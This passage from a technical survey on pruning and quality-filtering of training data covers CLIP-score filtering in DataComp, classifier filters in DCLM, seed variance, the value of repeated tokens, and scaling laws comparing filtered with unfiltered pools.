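Pruning methods that don't use labels depend on features from another network. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) tested one such method on food photographs and scenes, which differ from the ImageNet images used to pretrain many networks. The method sometimes did worse than random selection when its features were learned from the target images.

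Most pruning studies don't count the time spent on scoring, although scoring usually means training a network and then running it on the whole pool. Liu and Han measured selection and training time together for 11 methods on four image datasets. On ImageNet, with 5% of the data kept, selection took 62–77% of the total time for the methods that score images. Keeping fewer images hardly reduces selection time, because the scoring network still has to process every image.

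They then compared methods at 16 time budgets, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, and let each method use its best combination of retention rate and epochs. The best method at every budget used no scoring. It was either a class-balanced random subset, a fresh random subset in every epoch, or the full pool trained for fewer epochs. On ImageNet, with about 18 GPU-hours per method, the full pool reached 66.2% accuracy, a random subset 65.8% and Herding 64.1%. Choosing the images for Herding took about five and a half hours.

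Scoring can find better images and still be a poor use of time. On Tiny ImageNet with 10% of the images kept, the corrected Herding beat a random subset of the same size by 3.9 points. A random subset of about 14% would have matched it, and the time spent on selection would have been enough to train on a random 30%.

Reusing a subset for many training runs spreads the compute spent on selecting it across those runs, but a random subset of the same size saves as much training time and takes almost no compute to draw. Even with reuse, scoring is therefore worthwhile only if it gives higher accuracy than the random subset.

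## Filtering web data at a fixed training budget

People had already curated the benchmark datasets in the last section, so a filter had little to remove. Web data, by contrast, contains spam, menus, broken text and captions unrelated to their pictures, and there is often far more of it than a team has the compute to train on. With a fixed training budget, discarding web data therefore hurts the model less than discarding curated images, because the model would have used most of the discarded examples only once or not at all.

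### How web filters score a document

The simplest filters are hand-written rules. A rule for text may drop pages in the wrong language, very short pages, or pages that repeat the same lines. Rules take little compute, but they can't distinguish a fluent advertisement from a good explanation.

Classifier-based filtering tries to make that distinction. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the standard procedure:

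1. Choose reference texts that count as good, such as encyclopedia articles or careful answers to questions. There are usually far too few of them to train a language model on.
2. Take equal numbers of reference texts and random web pages, and convert each into a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its content.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Run the classifier on every web page. The page's quality score is the estimated probability that it came from the reference set.
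5. Set a retention rate, say 10%, and keep the pages with the highest scores.

Random web pages serve as the negative examples, although some of them are good, so nobody labels any page as bad. The developers of GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM all used versions of this method.

For images with captions, the usual score comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and its own caption similar embeddings. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. A photograph of a dog scores much higher with the caption "a dog on a beach" than with "IMG_2041".

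### DataComp: the same number of samples for every dataset

Gadre and colleagues built DataComp in 2023 from 12.8 billion image–text pairs in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Participants choose a subset of the pairs, and a fixed program trains a CLIP model on it from scratch. The program then tests the model on 38 datasets zero-shot, meaning without further training on the test tasks.

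DataComp argues against comparing only datasets of equal size, because a filter also determines how much data remains. In practice, a team is limited by how many pairs it can collect and how much computation it can use. At DataComp's largest scale, every run therefore starts from the same pool and processes 12.8 billion samples, so training makes two passes over a subset of 6.4 billion pairs and four over a subset of 3.2 billion.

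Gadre and colleagues included random subsets with 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the pool to separate the effect of dataset size from that of compute. Larger random subsets always did better, but the loss from using a smaller one was substantial only when a small fraction of the pool remained. When they filtered by CLIP score instead, performance peaked when they kept about 30% of the pool.

The table shows results at the largest scale, in percent. The strictest filter keeps pairs that are in the top 30% by CLIP score and whose images resemble ImageNet photographs.

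| Training set | Pairs | Passes | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 12.8 billion | 1 | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 3.4 | 76.4 | 65.0 |
| Top 30%, ImageNet-like images only | 1.4 billion | 9 | 79.2 | 66.3 |

The strictest filter beat the unfiltered pool by 6.9 points on ImageNet. If random subsets behave at this scale as they did in the subset experiments, a random subset of 1.4 billion pairs would do worse than the whole pool, so the filter would beat it by more than 6.9 points.

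Some of that lead comes from selecting images that resemble those in the ImageNet test. Gadre and colleagues sorted the pool's images into 100,000 clusters and kept the clusters closest to ImageNet's training images. This step added 2.8 points on ImageNet but only 1.3 on average across all 38 tests. Filtering by CLIP score alone, which does not use ImageNet, added 4.1 points on ImageNet and 2.9 on average.

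A filter can also raise scores on one kind of test and lower them on another. In a smaller version of the benchmark, with 1.28 billion pairs, keeping only English captions that contained words from ImageNet's class names raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 56.1% but lowered the score on retrieval (matching images with captions) from 41.9 to 35.2.

### DCLM: the equivalent for text

*DataComp-LM*, or DCLM (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), applies the design to language models, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Participants can choose among five scales, from a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion. Each scale has its own pool, about 57 times as large as its training budget.

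Because the pool is much larger than the budget, the full pool and the matched random subset are the same baseline here, as in the low-budget example earlier. The baseline in DCLM's filter comparison is text that had already passed the hand-written rules of RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset, rather than raw web text. The comparison therefore measures what a learned score adds to those rules.

The main measure, CORE, averages accuracy over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 28.8 billion tokens, scored 27.5 when the data was filtered by the rules alone. Adding fastText, a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of adjacent words, raised the score to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful instead gave 28.6. Three of the seven methods did worse than the rules alone, including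 one that ranked pages by how likely other pages are to link to them.

The choice of reference texts mattered more than the choice between most of these methods. At 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, a fastText filter with Wikipedia as its reference set scored 35.7. The best reference set scored 41.0 and combined OpenHermes 2.5 (machine-written answers to instructions) with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. RefinedWeb, which uses no classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale, so filtering with Wikipedia as the reference was probably no better than using no classifier.

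At the smaller scale, switching to a better program for extracting text from web pages raised CORE by 3.4 points, while the fastText filter raised it by 2.7. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sufficiently explore variation between random seeds, which matters most for gaps of this size.

### Recent tests against random samples

Having a large language model rate billions of pages is too expensive, so many teams have it rate a sample and train a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) replace the classifier with clustering in *TBDFILTERING*. They group documents with similar embeddings into a tree of clusters and have Gemini 2.5 Flash rate up to 100 pieces of text from a cluster on a scale from 0 to 5. If the average is clearly high or clearly low, they keep or discard the whole cluster. Otherwise they repeat the test on its sub-clusters.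 Gemini had to rate less than 10% of the text.

Gemma 3 models trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens from the highest-scoring documents did better on eight benchmarks, by 1% to 5% on average, than models trained on the same number of tokens drawn at random from the same dataset. These are relative gains, so a score of 50 would rise to between 50.5 and 52.5.

The next table gives the plain average of the eight published scores for models trained on FineWeb, a web dataset of about 4.1 trillion tokens. The filter kept about 4% of those tokens. The "educational classifier" predicts how educational a language model would rate a page.

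| Parameters | Random sample | Educational classifier | Clustering, general-quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 39.4 | 39.2 | 41.2 |
| 1 billion | 44.2 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| 4 billion | 48.8 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Nearly all of the educational classifier's gain came from ARC, a set of school science questions. At 4 billion parameters, ARC accuracy rose from 37.9% to 48.5%, while the average score on the other seven benchmarks hardly changed. The clustering method's gains were spread across more benchmarks. Two of the eight benchmarks provide little evidence either way, because scores on them are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

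The results on C4, an older web dataset, suggest caution. C4 holds only 173 billion tokens, so any selection of 172 billion distinct tokens, filtered or random, would be almost the whole dataset. Yet the clustering filter beat the random sample by 1.3 to 1.8 points. Either the filtered runs repeated a smaller set of documents, or differences of that size can arise with almost no selection. Busa-Fekete and colleagues averaged each model's last ten checkpoints, which smooths out fluctuations late in training but does not show how much a second run with another seed would differ.

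A strict filter can leave trillions of tokens of English web text, but German has only hundreds of billions in total, so strict filtering forces a model to train on the same text several times. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, tested whether this repetition is worthwhile. They had a large language model rate 500,000 German pages for coherence, information value and educational quality, then trained small models to imitate the ratings and used them to score all 496 million pages in their pool. Every language model then trained on 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks for models with 350 million parameters.

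| Training set | Distinct tokens | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent pages | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5 |
| Informative pages | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational pages | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| Pages that pass all three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Another team's strict filter | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

Coherent pages beat the random sample by 2.1 points, with the same number of distinct tokens and passes in both sets. The set that passed all three filters had 28 billion tokens, repeated 3.6 times, and beat 100 billion random tokens used once by 4.9 points. With 1 billion parameters, the lead was 5.1 points (42.0 against 36.8). Aynetdinov and colleagues did not train on a random 28 billion tokens repeated 3.6 times, but such a set would be unlikely to beat 100 billion random tokens used once. The selection effect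 is therefore probably at least as large as the reported gap.

Using a separate tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for each training set favoured the filtered data. Tokenizers built from filtered text needed about 11% fewer tokens per word on their own training text, so the filtered model saw roughly 13% more words within the same 100 billion tokens.

Strict filtering alone does not help, as the last row shows. The other team's filter kept short pages, averaging about 300 tokens, and did worse than random selection. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models used for rating, though training for 4.8 passes over only 21 billion tokens may also have contributed.

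Their own filters also improved results outside multiple-choice benchmarks. After identical fine-tuning on German instructions, the smaller model trained on random pages answered 9.1% of 1,000 new prompts correctly, as judged by three language models, and the one trained on the strictest set answered 14.4%.

### A second seed can halve the gain

None of these comparisons shows how much the results would vary if researchers repeated the experiments. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens in each of four languages, using a random sample of web text as the baseline.

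The classifier has its own seed, which determines the reference texts and web pages it trains on. With the same recipe, a new seed gives a slightly different classifier, which ranks the pages differently and so keeps a different set. The table shows average benchmark accuracy in percent.

| Language | Random sample | Filtered | Filtered, new classifier seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.5 | 40.9 | 40.1 |
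| Spanish | 36.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 |
| Chinese | 40.2 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Arabic | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.3 |

The new seed cut the filter's lead over the random sample from 1.4 points to 0.6 in French and raised it from 1.2 to 2.0 in Spanish. Both versions beat random selection in French, Spanish and Chinese, but there was almost nothing to gain in Arabic.

Turki and colleagues found that accuracy changed by 0.3 points when they kept the French classifier and changed only the seed for training the language model, compared with 0.8 points when they used a new classifier. They conclude that the choice of data matters more than the randomness of training. That may be right, but each figure comes from a single repeat, and they also did only one run on the random sample.

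Seed effects of 0.8 points are small compared with the German gain of about 5 points, but not compared with the 1.8 to 2.7 points that clustering added on FineWeb or with most differences between rival filters. The comparison is rough because the studies use different benchmarks, but when a team tests several filters with one training run each, the best score may be due to the random seed.

### What the score selects

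Nait Saada and colleagues tested the usual explanation for classifier-based filtering, which is that it finds web pages resembling the reference texts. If this fully explained filtering, a model trained on the kept pages should also predict the reference texts better. They ran the test with models of 350 million parameters and several reference sets.

As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, generally rose. Mild filtering usually reduced loss on the reference set, but strict filtering raised it again, in two cases above the loss of a model trained on unfiltered web text. The exception was the run that used ARC-Easy as the reference set, where both measures improved together.

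The reason lies in what the classifier estimates. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of reference texts and web pages gives page $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ are the probabilities of drawing that page from the reference set and from the web. The score depends only on the ratio of the two. A page gets a high score if it is much more common in the reference set than on the web, even if it is unusual in both.

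Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only three kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Reference set | Whole web | Score | Top half of the web | Top 1% of the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 20% | 1% | 0.95 | 2% | 100% |
| News | 70% | 35% | 0.67 | 70% | 0% |
| Forum posts | 10% | 64% | 0.14 | 28% | 0% |

News makes up most of the reference set, but explanations score highest because they are rare on the web. Keeping the top half of the web data brings the mix closer to the reference set, but keeping the top 1% leaves only explanations, and a model trained on those will be bad at predicting the other 80% of the reference texts.

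The extra loss from training on the wrong mix is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the sum over the three kinds of

$$\text{reference share} \times \ln\frac{\text{reference share}}{\text{training share}}$$

The loss is 0.90 for the whole web and 0.36 for the top half. For the top 1% it is infinite, because two kinds of text are missing from that subset. A real model would give those texts some probability, so its loss would be high but finite.

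The measurements fit this account. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into ten equal parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss on the highest-scoring part kept falling, while loss on the lowest-scoring part rose sharply. The filter had in effect discarded the part of its own reference set that resembled ordinary web text and kept the part closer to the benchmarks. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top tenth of this reference set improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, but fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole set did not.

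They also tried a method that does imitate the reference set, by sampling web pages so that their mix of topics matched it. When the reference set was a general collection of instructions and answers, this method gave lower loss on that set than classifier-based filtering, but lower benchmark accuracy.

Another of their experiments mostly compares a loose filter with a strict one. They kept the top 20% of web text and treated it as a new, very large reference set. A model trained directly on this set reached an accuracy of 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier on the set, and a model trained on the top 1% by that classifier's scores reached 53.8%. Because the reference set was itself mildly filtered web text, the result does not show that filtered web pages are better training data than carefully chosen texts.

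Nait Saada and colleagues propose a test of whether a higher classifier score means higher quality in general. They call data cleaner if a model trained on it has lower loss even on dirty text than a model trained on that dirty text. This can happen because real training is imperfect and clean data can be easier to learn from. The test mostly worked as expected when they made text dirty by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but not when they ranked data by classifier score. They conclude that the score mostly reflects similarity in style or subject.

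For the same reason, benchmark results may overstate the benefit of these filters. Exam questions resemble the explanatory text that the filters favour, so a benchmark made of them is close to the selected test set $T_\tau$ described earlier. A gain on such a benchmark is weak evidence of a gain on dialogue, fiction or forum posts. In the German experiment, the educational filter scored eight points higher than the coherence filter on easy science questions but almost two points lower on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a story passage.

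Copies of test questions in the training data do not seem to explain the gains. When Li and colleagues removed text that matched questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, from their filtered set and trained again, the MMLU score went from 51.8 to 52.7. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training text, a further sign that the filter's score measures something other than what readers mean by quality.

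Formatting may explain part of the benefit of filtering. Turki and colleagues trained a classifier only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, then used it to filter French. A model trained on the filtered text scored 41.5%, compared with 40.9% when the French classifier did the filtering, a difference within the range of the seed effects. The classifier may have learned something general about informative writing. It may also have learned to recognise the layout of Wikipedia articles and instruction datasets, which is similar in every language. Turki and colleagues say their experiments cannot distinguish these explanations.

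### When stricter filtering hurts

Leo Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that aggressively filtering Common Crawl made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao suggests that the quality score is an imperfect proxy for what researchers want, and that selecting too strongly for it eventually harms the real goal.

Later experiments place that point at different levels of filtering. In DCLM, keeping the top 10% of documents gave a CORE score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. Nait Saada and colleagues also found that a strict filter worked best for most reference sets, but when the reference set was mathematical web pages, accuracy fell once the filter became too narrow. They suggest that it had started to select only specialised documents.

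With a multilingual classifier, Turki and colleagues got better results in French from keeping 15% than from keeping 10% (42.1% against 40.6%). Keeping 15% was also better in Spanish, but by only 0.4 points, and in Chinese keeping 10% was better by 0.3 points. Only the French difference is larger than the seed effects.

The Arabic pool was too small for a strict filter. Keeping 56% of the text gave 37.6% accuracy. Keeping 10% meant repeating the same text ten times to fill the budget, and accuracy fell to 37.0%, no better than with a random sample. The German filter still helped with 3.6 passes over the filtered text. The two studies differ in language, classifier and benchmarks as well as in the number of repeats, so they do not establish how many repeats are too many, but they do show that a retention rate that works for English can be too strict for a language with less text.

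## What happens when the training budget grows

Most comparisons in the last section use a training budget small enough that the unfiltered run trains on each page at most once. With a larger budget, the filtered run has to repeat pages sooner than the unfiltered run, so whether filtering stays ahead depends on how quickly repeated examples lose their value.

### What a repeated token is worth

An example changes a model roughly in proportion to the model's error on it. The first pass over a page reduces that error, so a second pass makes smaller changes. A larger share of the remaining error comes from details specific to that page, such as its exact wording, and learning them barely improves predictions on new text. After enough passes, further training on the page makes those predictions worse.

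Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the decline. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for up to 16 epochs, and also trained each model size for a single epoch on datasets of various sizes. For every repeated run, they looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss. If a run processes $D$ tokens in total, $U$ of them distinct, and matches one epoch on $U_{\text{eq}}$ fresh tokens, the average value of a repeated token is

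$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

Suppose a model that makes four passes over 1 billion tokens ends with the same loss as a model that makes one pass over 3.4 billion. The 3 billion repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as 2.4 billion fresh ones would have, so $\eta$ is 0.8.

In the second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. After eight epochs, the average value was still about 0.65 for models that processed 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or below for those that processed five. A negative value means that the model would have done better to stop after one pass. The average value falls to one half after about

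$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

epochs, where $N$ is the number of parameters. In the measurements, this was four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

Compared with a run on the same number of fresh tokens, $R$ epochs of repetition raised the loss by about $0.02\,z^{1.07}$ bits per byte, with

$$z = (R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

At a fixed training budget, a filter that keeps half as much data halves $U$ and doubles $R$, so $z$ more than quadruples. A larger model also raises $z$. On the same 1 billion distinct tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters after fewer than four. When Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more distinct web text, the best number of epochs stayed near four. Weight decay would have reduced the harm from repetition, but they did not use it, so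 the constants in these formulas depend on the training recipe.

### A half-life for repeated images

Sachin Goyal, Pratyush Maini and colleagues built the same decline into a scaling law for CLIP models in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*. They start from the usual power law, in which error is $a n^b + d$. Here $n$ is the number of samples processed, $d$ is the error that no amount of training removes, and $b$ is negative. The further $b$ lies below zero, the more each sample helps. Repetition shrinks it:

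$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

The half-life $\tau$ is the number of repeats after which $b$ has halved. If the set holds $m$ samples, the error after $k$ passes is

$$d + a\,m^{b_1}\times 2^{\,b_2}\times\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^{b_3}\times\cdots\times\left(\tfrac{k}{k-1}\right)^{b_k}$$

Each further pass multiplies the removable part of the error by a factor below 1, and the factor approaches 1 as $b_k$ shrinks.

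To estimate these numbers, Goyal and colleagues ranked captioned web images by a version of the CLIP score that ignores text inside the image. They trained separate models on each of the top four tenths. The best tenth gave $b = -0.18$, and the fourth-best tenth gave $-0.10$. After four passes, another pass over the best tenth helped less than a first pass over the fourth-best, which implies a half-life of roughly four repeats. With that half-life, the second pass over the best tenth multiplies the removable error by 0.90, against 0.88 for fresh data of the same quality. The tenth pass multiplies it by 0.996, against 0.98 for fresh data.

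Combining several tenths of the data lengthens the half-life. CLIP learns by comparing every image in a batch with every caption, so doubling the number of examples gives four times as many pairs, or twice as many per example. The law therefore doubles the half-life when the set doubles, and averages the values of $b$. It can then predict the accuracy of a model trained on a mixture before anyone has trained one.

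The main experiment used a pool of 128 million image–text pairs from DataComp. The filter, copied from the LAION dataset, keeps pairs with a CLIP score above 0.28, about 12.8 million pairs or a tenth of the pool. The table gives the average result over 18 tests.

| Samples processed | Passes over the filtered set | Passes over the pool | Better training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 10 | 1 | Filtered, by 7.5 points |
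| About 450 million | 35 | 3.5 | Level |
| 640 million | 50 | 5 | Whole pool |

Despite the reversal, a team with a large budget can still benefit from filtering. According to the fitted law, the best set for ImageNet accuracy was the top 10% of the pool up to about 100 million samples, the top 20% up to 350 million and the top 30% after that. Loosening the filter as the budget grew did better than keeping it strict, until the budget was large enough that training on the whole pool did better. Goyal and colleagues warn that this point could come much later in a larger pool, where the half-life is longer, and that they do not know whether their fitted values hold for a pool 100 times the size.

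### Ten passes over filtered text

Alex Fang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on text in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. Their larger set had passed only the hand-written RefinedWeb rules, and their filtered set, DCLM-Baseline, was the top tenth of it by classifier score. Ten epochs on the filtered set therefore used as many tokens as one epoch on the larger set, and produced better models at several budgets. The largest budget was 252 billion tokens for a model with 12.6 billion parameters.

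The result at that budget depended on weight decay. The next table shows CORE benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for models that each processed 252 billion filtered tokens.

| Epochs | Distinct tokens | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
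| 10 | 25 billion | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

With the default weight decay, training for ten epochs scored 0.061 lower than training for one epoch on distinct text. Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of that gap. Comparing filters with one fixed recipe therefore puts the strictest filter at the greatest disadvantage, because its smaller dataset is repeated the most.

Fang and colleagues also found that better datasets did not tolerate more repetition than worse ones. If anything, tolerance depended on how many tokens the model processed per parameter. They expect the ranking to reverse when text is much scarcer than compute, with a couple of passes over the RefinedWeb text beating many passes over its top tenth. Their experiments stopped at one pass over the larger set, so they did not test this.

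The number of passes over a real filtered set also understates repetition, because the set contains near-duplicates. One version of DCLM-Baseline contained 33% near-duplicate documents, and a version built from 20 times as many crawl files contained 83%. Fang and colleagues deliberately repeated good documents more often than mediocre ones. Drawing 138 billion tokens from a sample of 280 billion, they got a CORE score of 41.2 (out of 100) with up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the rest, and 40.4 when they favoured variety over copies. The gain is small, but the method avoids having to either keep or discard each document outright.

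Aynetdinov and colleagues doubled the budget of the German experiment described in the last section to 200 billion tokens. Training on their strictest set, which had 28 billion distinct tokens, now took 7.2 passes, while the random baseline had new pages for the whole run. The filtered set still gave better results. After instruction fine-tuning, the 350-million-parameter model trained on it answered 19.7% of prompts correctly, against 11.2% for the model trained on random pages.

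### Removing the limit on compute

Mohri and colleagues asked whether training on filtered data ever beats training on the whole pool when compute is unlimited. They compared datasets by the lowest loss that any model size and any length of training can reach. The pool was a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with no quality filtering, and they applied five filters to it.

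| Filter | What it keeps | Share of the pool | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
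| DCLM-Baseline | The best of those, after deduplication, by classifier score | 2.1% | 14 million |

The models were dense transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, and ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters across the whole study. For each model and dataset, Mohri and colleagues did separate training runs of increasing length and tuned the weight decay. They averaged the test loss over C4, FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and Cosmopedia (machine-written educational text).

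At low compute, the unfiltered pool gave the worst loss of the six datasets. The smallest model never did better on the pool than on any of the four looser filtered sets, even after 100 billion training tokens. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the pool overtook all five filtered sets, and did so earlier as model size increased. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from training a 1-billion-parameter model on the pool, and the loss was still improving with model size.

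Two of the three test sets are the kind of educational text that quality filters tend to keep, so they did not obviously give the unfiltered pool an advantage. A fairer objection is that DCLM-Baseline had only 14 million tokens left, far too few for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore gave it 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, and with enough training the pool and the looser filters still did better. The experiment had no matched random subsets, so it measures how much discarding the rest of the pool hurts but does not separate this from the effect of selection. Benchmark questions on science and everyday reasoning showed roughly the same trends, with much more noise.

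### Extrapolating to all of Common Crawl

To test whether the result depends on pool size, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on pools of up to 10 billion tokens. For each pool, they recorded the first point at which training on it gave a lower loss than the best the same model reached on RefinedWeb at any length of training. The table shows the approximate crossing points for the 1-billion-parameter model.

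| Pool | Passes over the pool at the crossing point | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion |

When the pool grew 15-fold, the training needed for it to overtake the filtered set grew about 150-fold. This is probably in part because the filtered set also grew, from 87 million to 1.3 billion tokens, so the model could train on it for longer before overfitting. With an 80-million-parameter model, the pool overtook the filtered set at the smallest pool size but not at the largest, so a larger pool needs a larger model to do so.

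The forecast for the full 240 trillion tokens comes from two separate fits, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the pool. In both, compute at the crossing point closely follows a power law in pool size, and extrapolating to the full pool gives about $10^{30}$ FLOPs. Mohri and colleagues put the largest recent pretraining runs at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, 2,000 times less than that, and cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030.

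By the compute formula given earlier, the forecast's $10^{30}$ FLOPs would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters at 600 tokens per parameter, which takes 42 passes over Common Crawl. With four passes, the same compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The forecast also extends the measured range of pool sizes by a factor of 24,000, and a good fit within that range is little evidence that the line stays straight beyond it. The forecast covers only RefinedWeb, and there is none for DCLM-Baseline, the strictest of the five filters.

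### Shuffled words, random strings and toxic text

To test how bad extra text can be and still help, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool. One was strings drawn from 10,000 made-up words of three to eight random letters. The other was real web pages from outside the pool, with the words on each page shuffled. The shuffled text they added was up to eight times the size of the original pool.

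The model with 15 million parameters did worse with any amount of random strings or shuffled pages. With 330 million parameters, the gap from random strings nearly closed, and adding 20% helped slightly. After about 11 billion training tokens, every mixture with shuffled pages except the largest gave a lower loss than the original pool. The largest had not caught up by 100 billion tokens, though its loss was still falling. A shuffled page about France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, so it contains information that the original pool may lack.

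The mixture with twice as much shuffled text as original text lost its advantage on the first token of a document, because a model can recognise shuffled text only after a few words.

The related studies that Mohri and colleagues summarise give mixed results. Ru and colleagues (2025) added random integers to pretraining text and saw only a small drop in performance. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found in a synthetic setting that junk data significantly reduces how much knowledge a model can store, which fits the poor results of the smallest model here. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining on toxic text gives a model better internal representations, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in later training. A comparison of pretraining losses would not show that benefit, or any harm that appears only in later training. The experiments with shuffled and random text do not include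 later training.

### Why a larger model can absorb bad data

The explanation that Mohri and colleagues propose is that a large model can process bad data with components that do not interfere with those it uses for good data. They prove a version of this for the simplest network with a hidden layer, a linear model that predicts a vector $Y$ from a vector $X$ as $UV^{\top}X$. The rank $r$ of $UV^{\top}$ limits how many independent patterns the model can hold. The data come from several sources, each with one pattern of its own, and the inputs of different sources never overlap, so an input always reveals its source. The lowest possible average squared error is then

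$$\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \sigma_{r+2}^2 + \cdots + \sigma_{\rho}^2 + \text{noise}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_\rho$ are the strengths of the $\rho$ patterns in the combined data, from strongest to weakest, and the noise is error that no model can remove. A pattern adds to the error only if it does not fit into the model.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the training data has two sources with separate outputs, junk with strength 3 and prose with strength 2. The junk is stronger because there is more of it. A rank-1 model can learn only one pattern, so it learns the junk and has an extra error of $2^2 = 4$, all of it on prose. Filtering out the junk helps a lot because the model then learns the prose instead. A rank-2 model learns both, so filtering doesn't help.

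The theorem explains why a model with enough capacity can tolerate bad data. It does not explain why shuffled pages improved the larger model, because in its set-up a second source can never improve performance on the first. It also assumes unlimited data, so overfitting cannot occur. Its most important assumption for real text is that inputs reveal their source. A page of random letters reveals its source within a word or two, but a false sentence in the style of an encyclopedia does not.

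For that case, Mohri and colleagues use another simple model, in which a network predicts the next word by a weighted vote among similar passages in its training data. Let $P$ be the share of the vote for the right word before filtering. The filter then lowers the loss on that word by

$$-\ln\left(P + (1-P)\,\frac{\text{share of wrong passages kept}}{\text{share of right passages kept}}\right)$$

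If 90% of the training passages on the capital of France give "Paris", a filter that keeps half of the correct passages and a quarter of the incorrect ones lowers the loss by 0.05. If only 50% do, the same filter lowers it by 0.29. A strict filter that keeps 1% of the correct passages and 2% of the incorrect ones raises the loss in both cases. Cheng and colleagues found that cleaning noisy annotators' labels helps most when the model cannot represent how the errors arise.

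To measure how often the web contradicts the facts, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for rare keywords from four subjects of the MMLU exam and used GPT-5 mini to check whether the matching pages supported or contradicted the right answer. On average, 2.03 pages supported the right answer to an astronomy question and 0.14 contradicted it. For world religions, the numbers were 5.89 and 0.00. In all four subjects, supporting pages were at least 12 times as common as contradicting ones. Exam facts with rare keywords are probably a favourable case, and the check does not cover rumours or topics on which false pages may outnumber true ones.

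### Why the studies seem to disagree

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, compared raw Common Crawl text with DCLM-Baseline on models that each processed 20 tokens per parameter. For the model with 80 million parameters, one pass over 1.6 billion raw tokens beat 32 passes over 50 million filtered ones. But with the number of distinct tokens and passes held equal, a larger share of filtered text always gave a better model. The loss of distinct text therefore outweighed the filter's gain in the first comparison, although the filter chose better text than a random draw would have.

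The table compares four text experiments at a training budget of one pass over the looser set. The quantity $z$, from Chai and Xiong, measures how heavy the repetition was and is calculated from the sizes reported in each study.

| Study | Parameters | Passes over the filtered set | Distinct filtered tokens per parameter | $z$ | Better set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aynetdinov and colleagues | 350 million | 7 | 80 | 0.1 | Filtered |
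| Fang and colleagues | 12.6 billion | 10 | 2 | 4.5 | Filtered |
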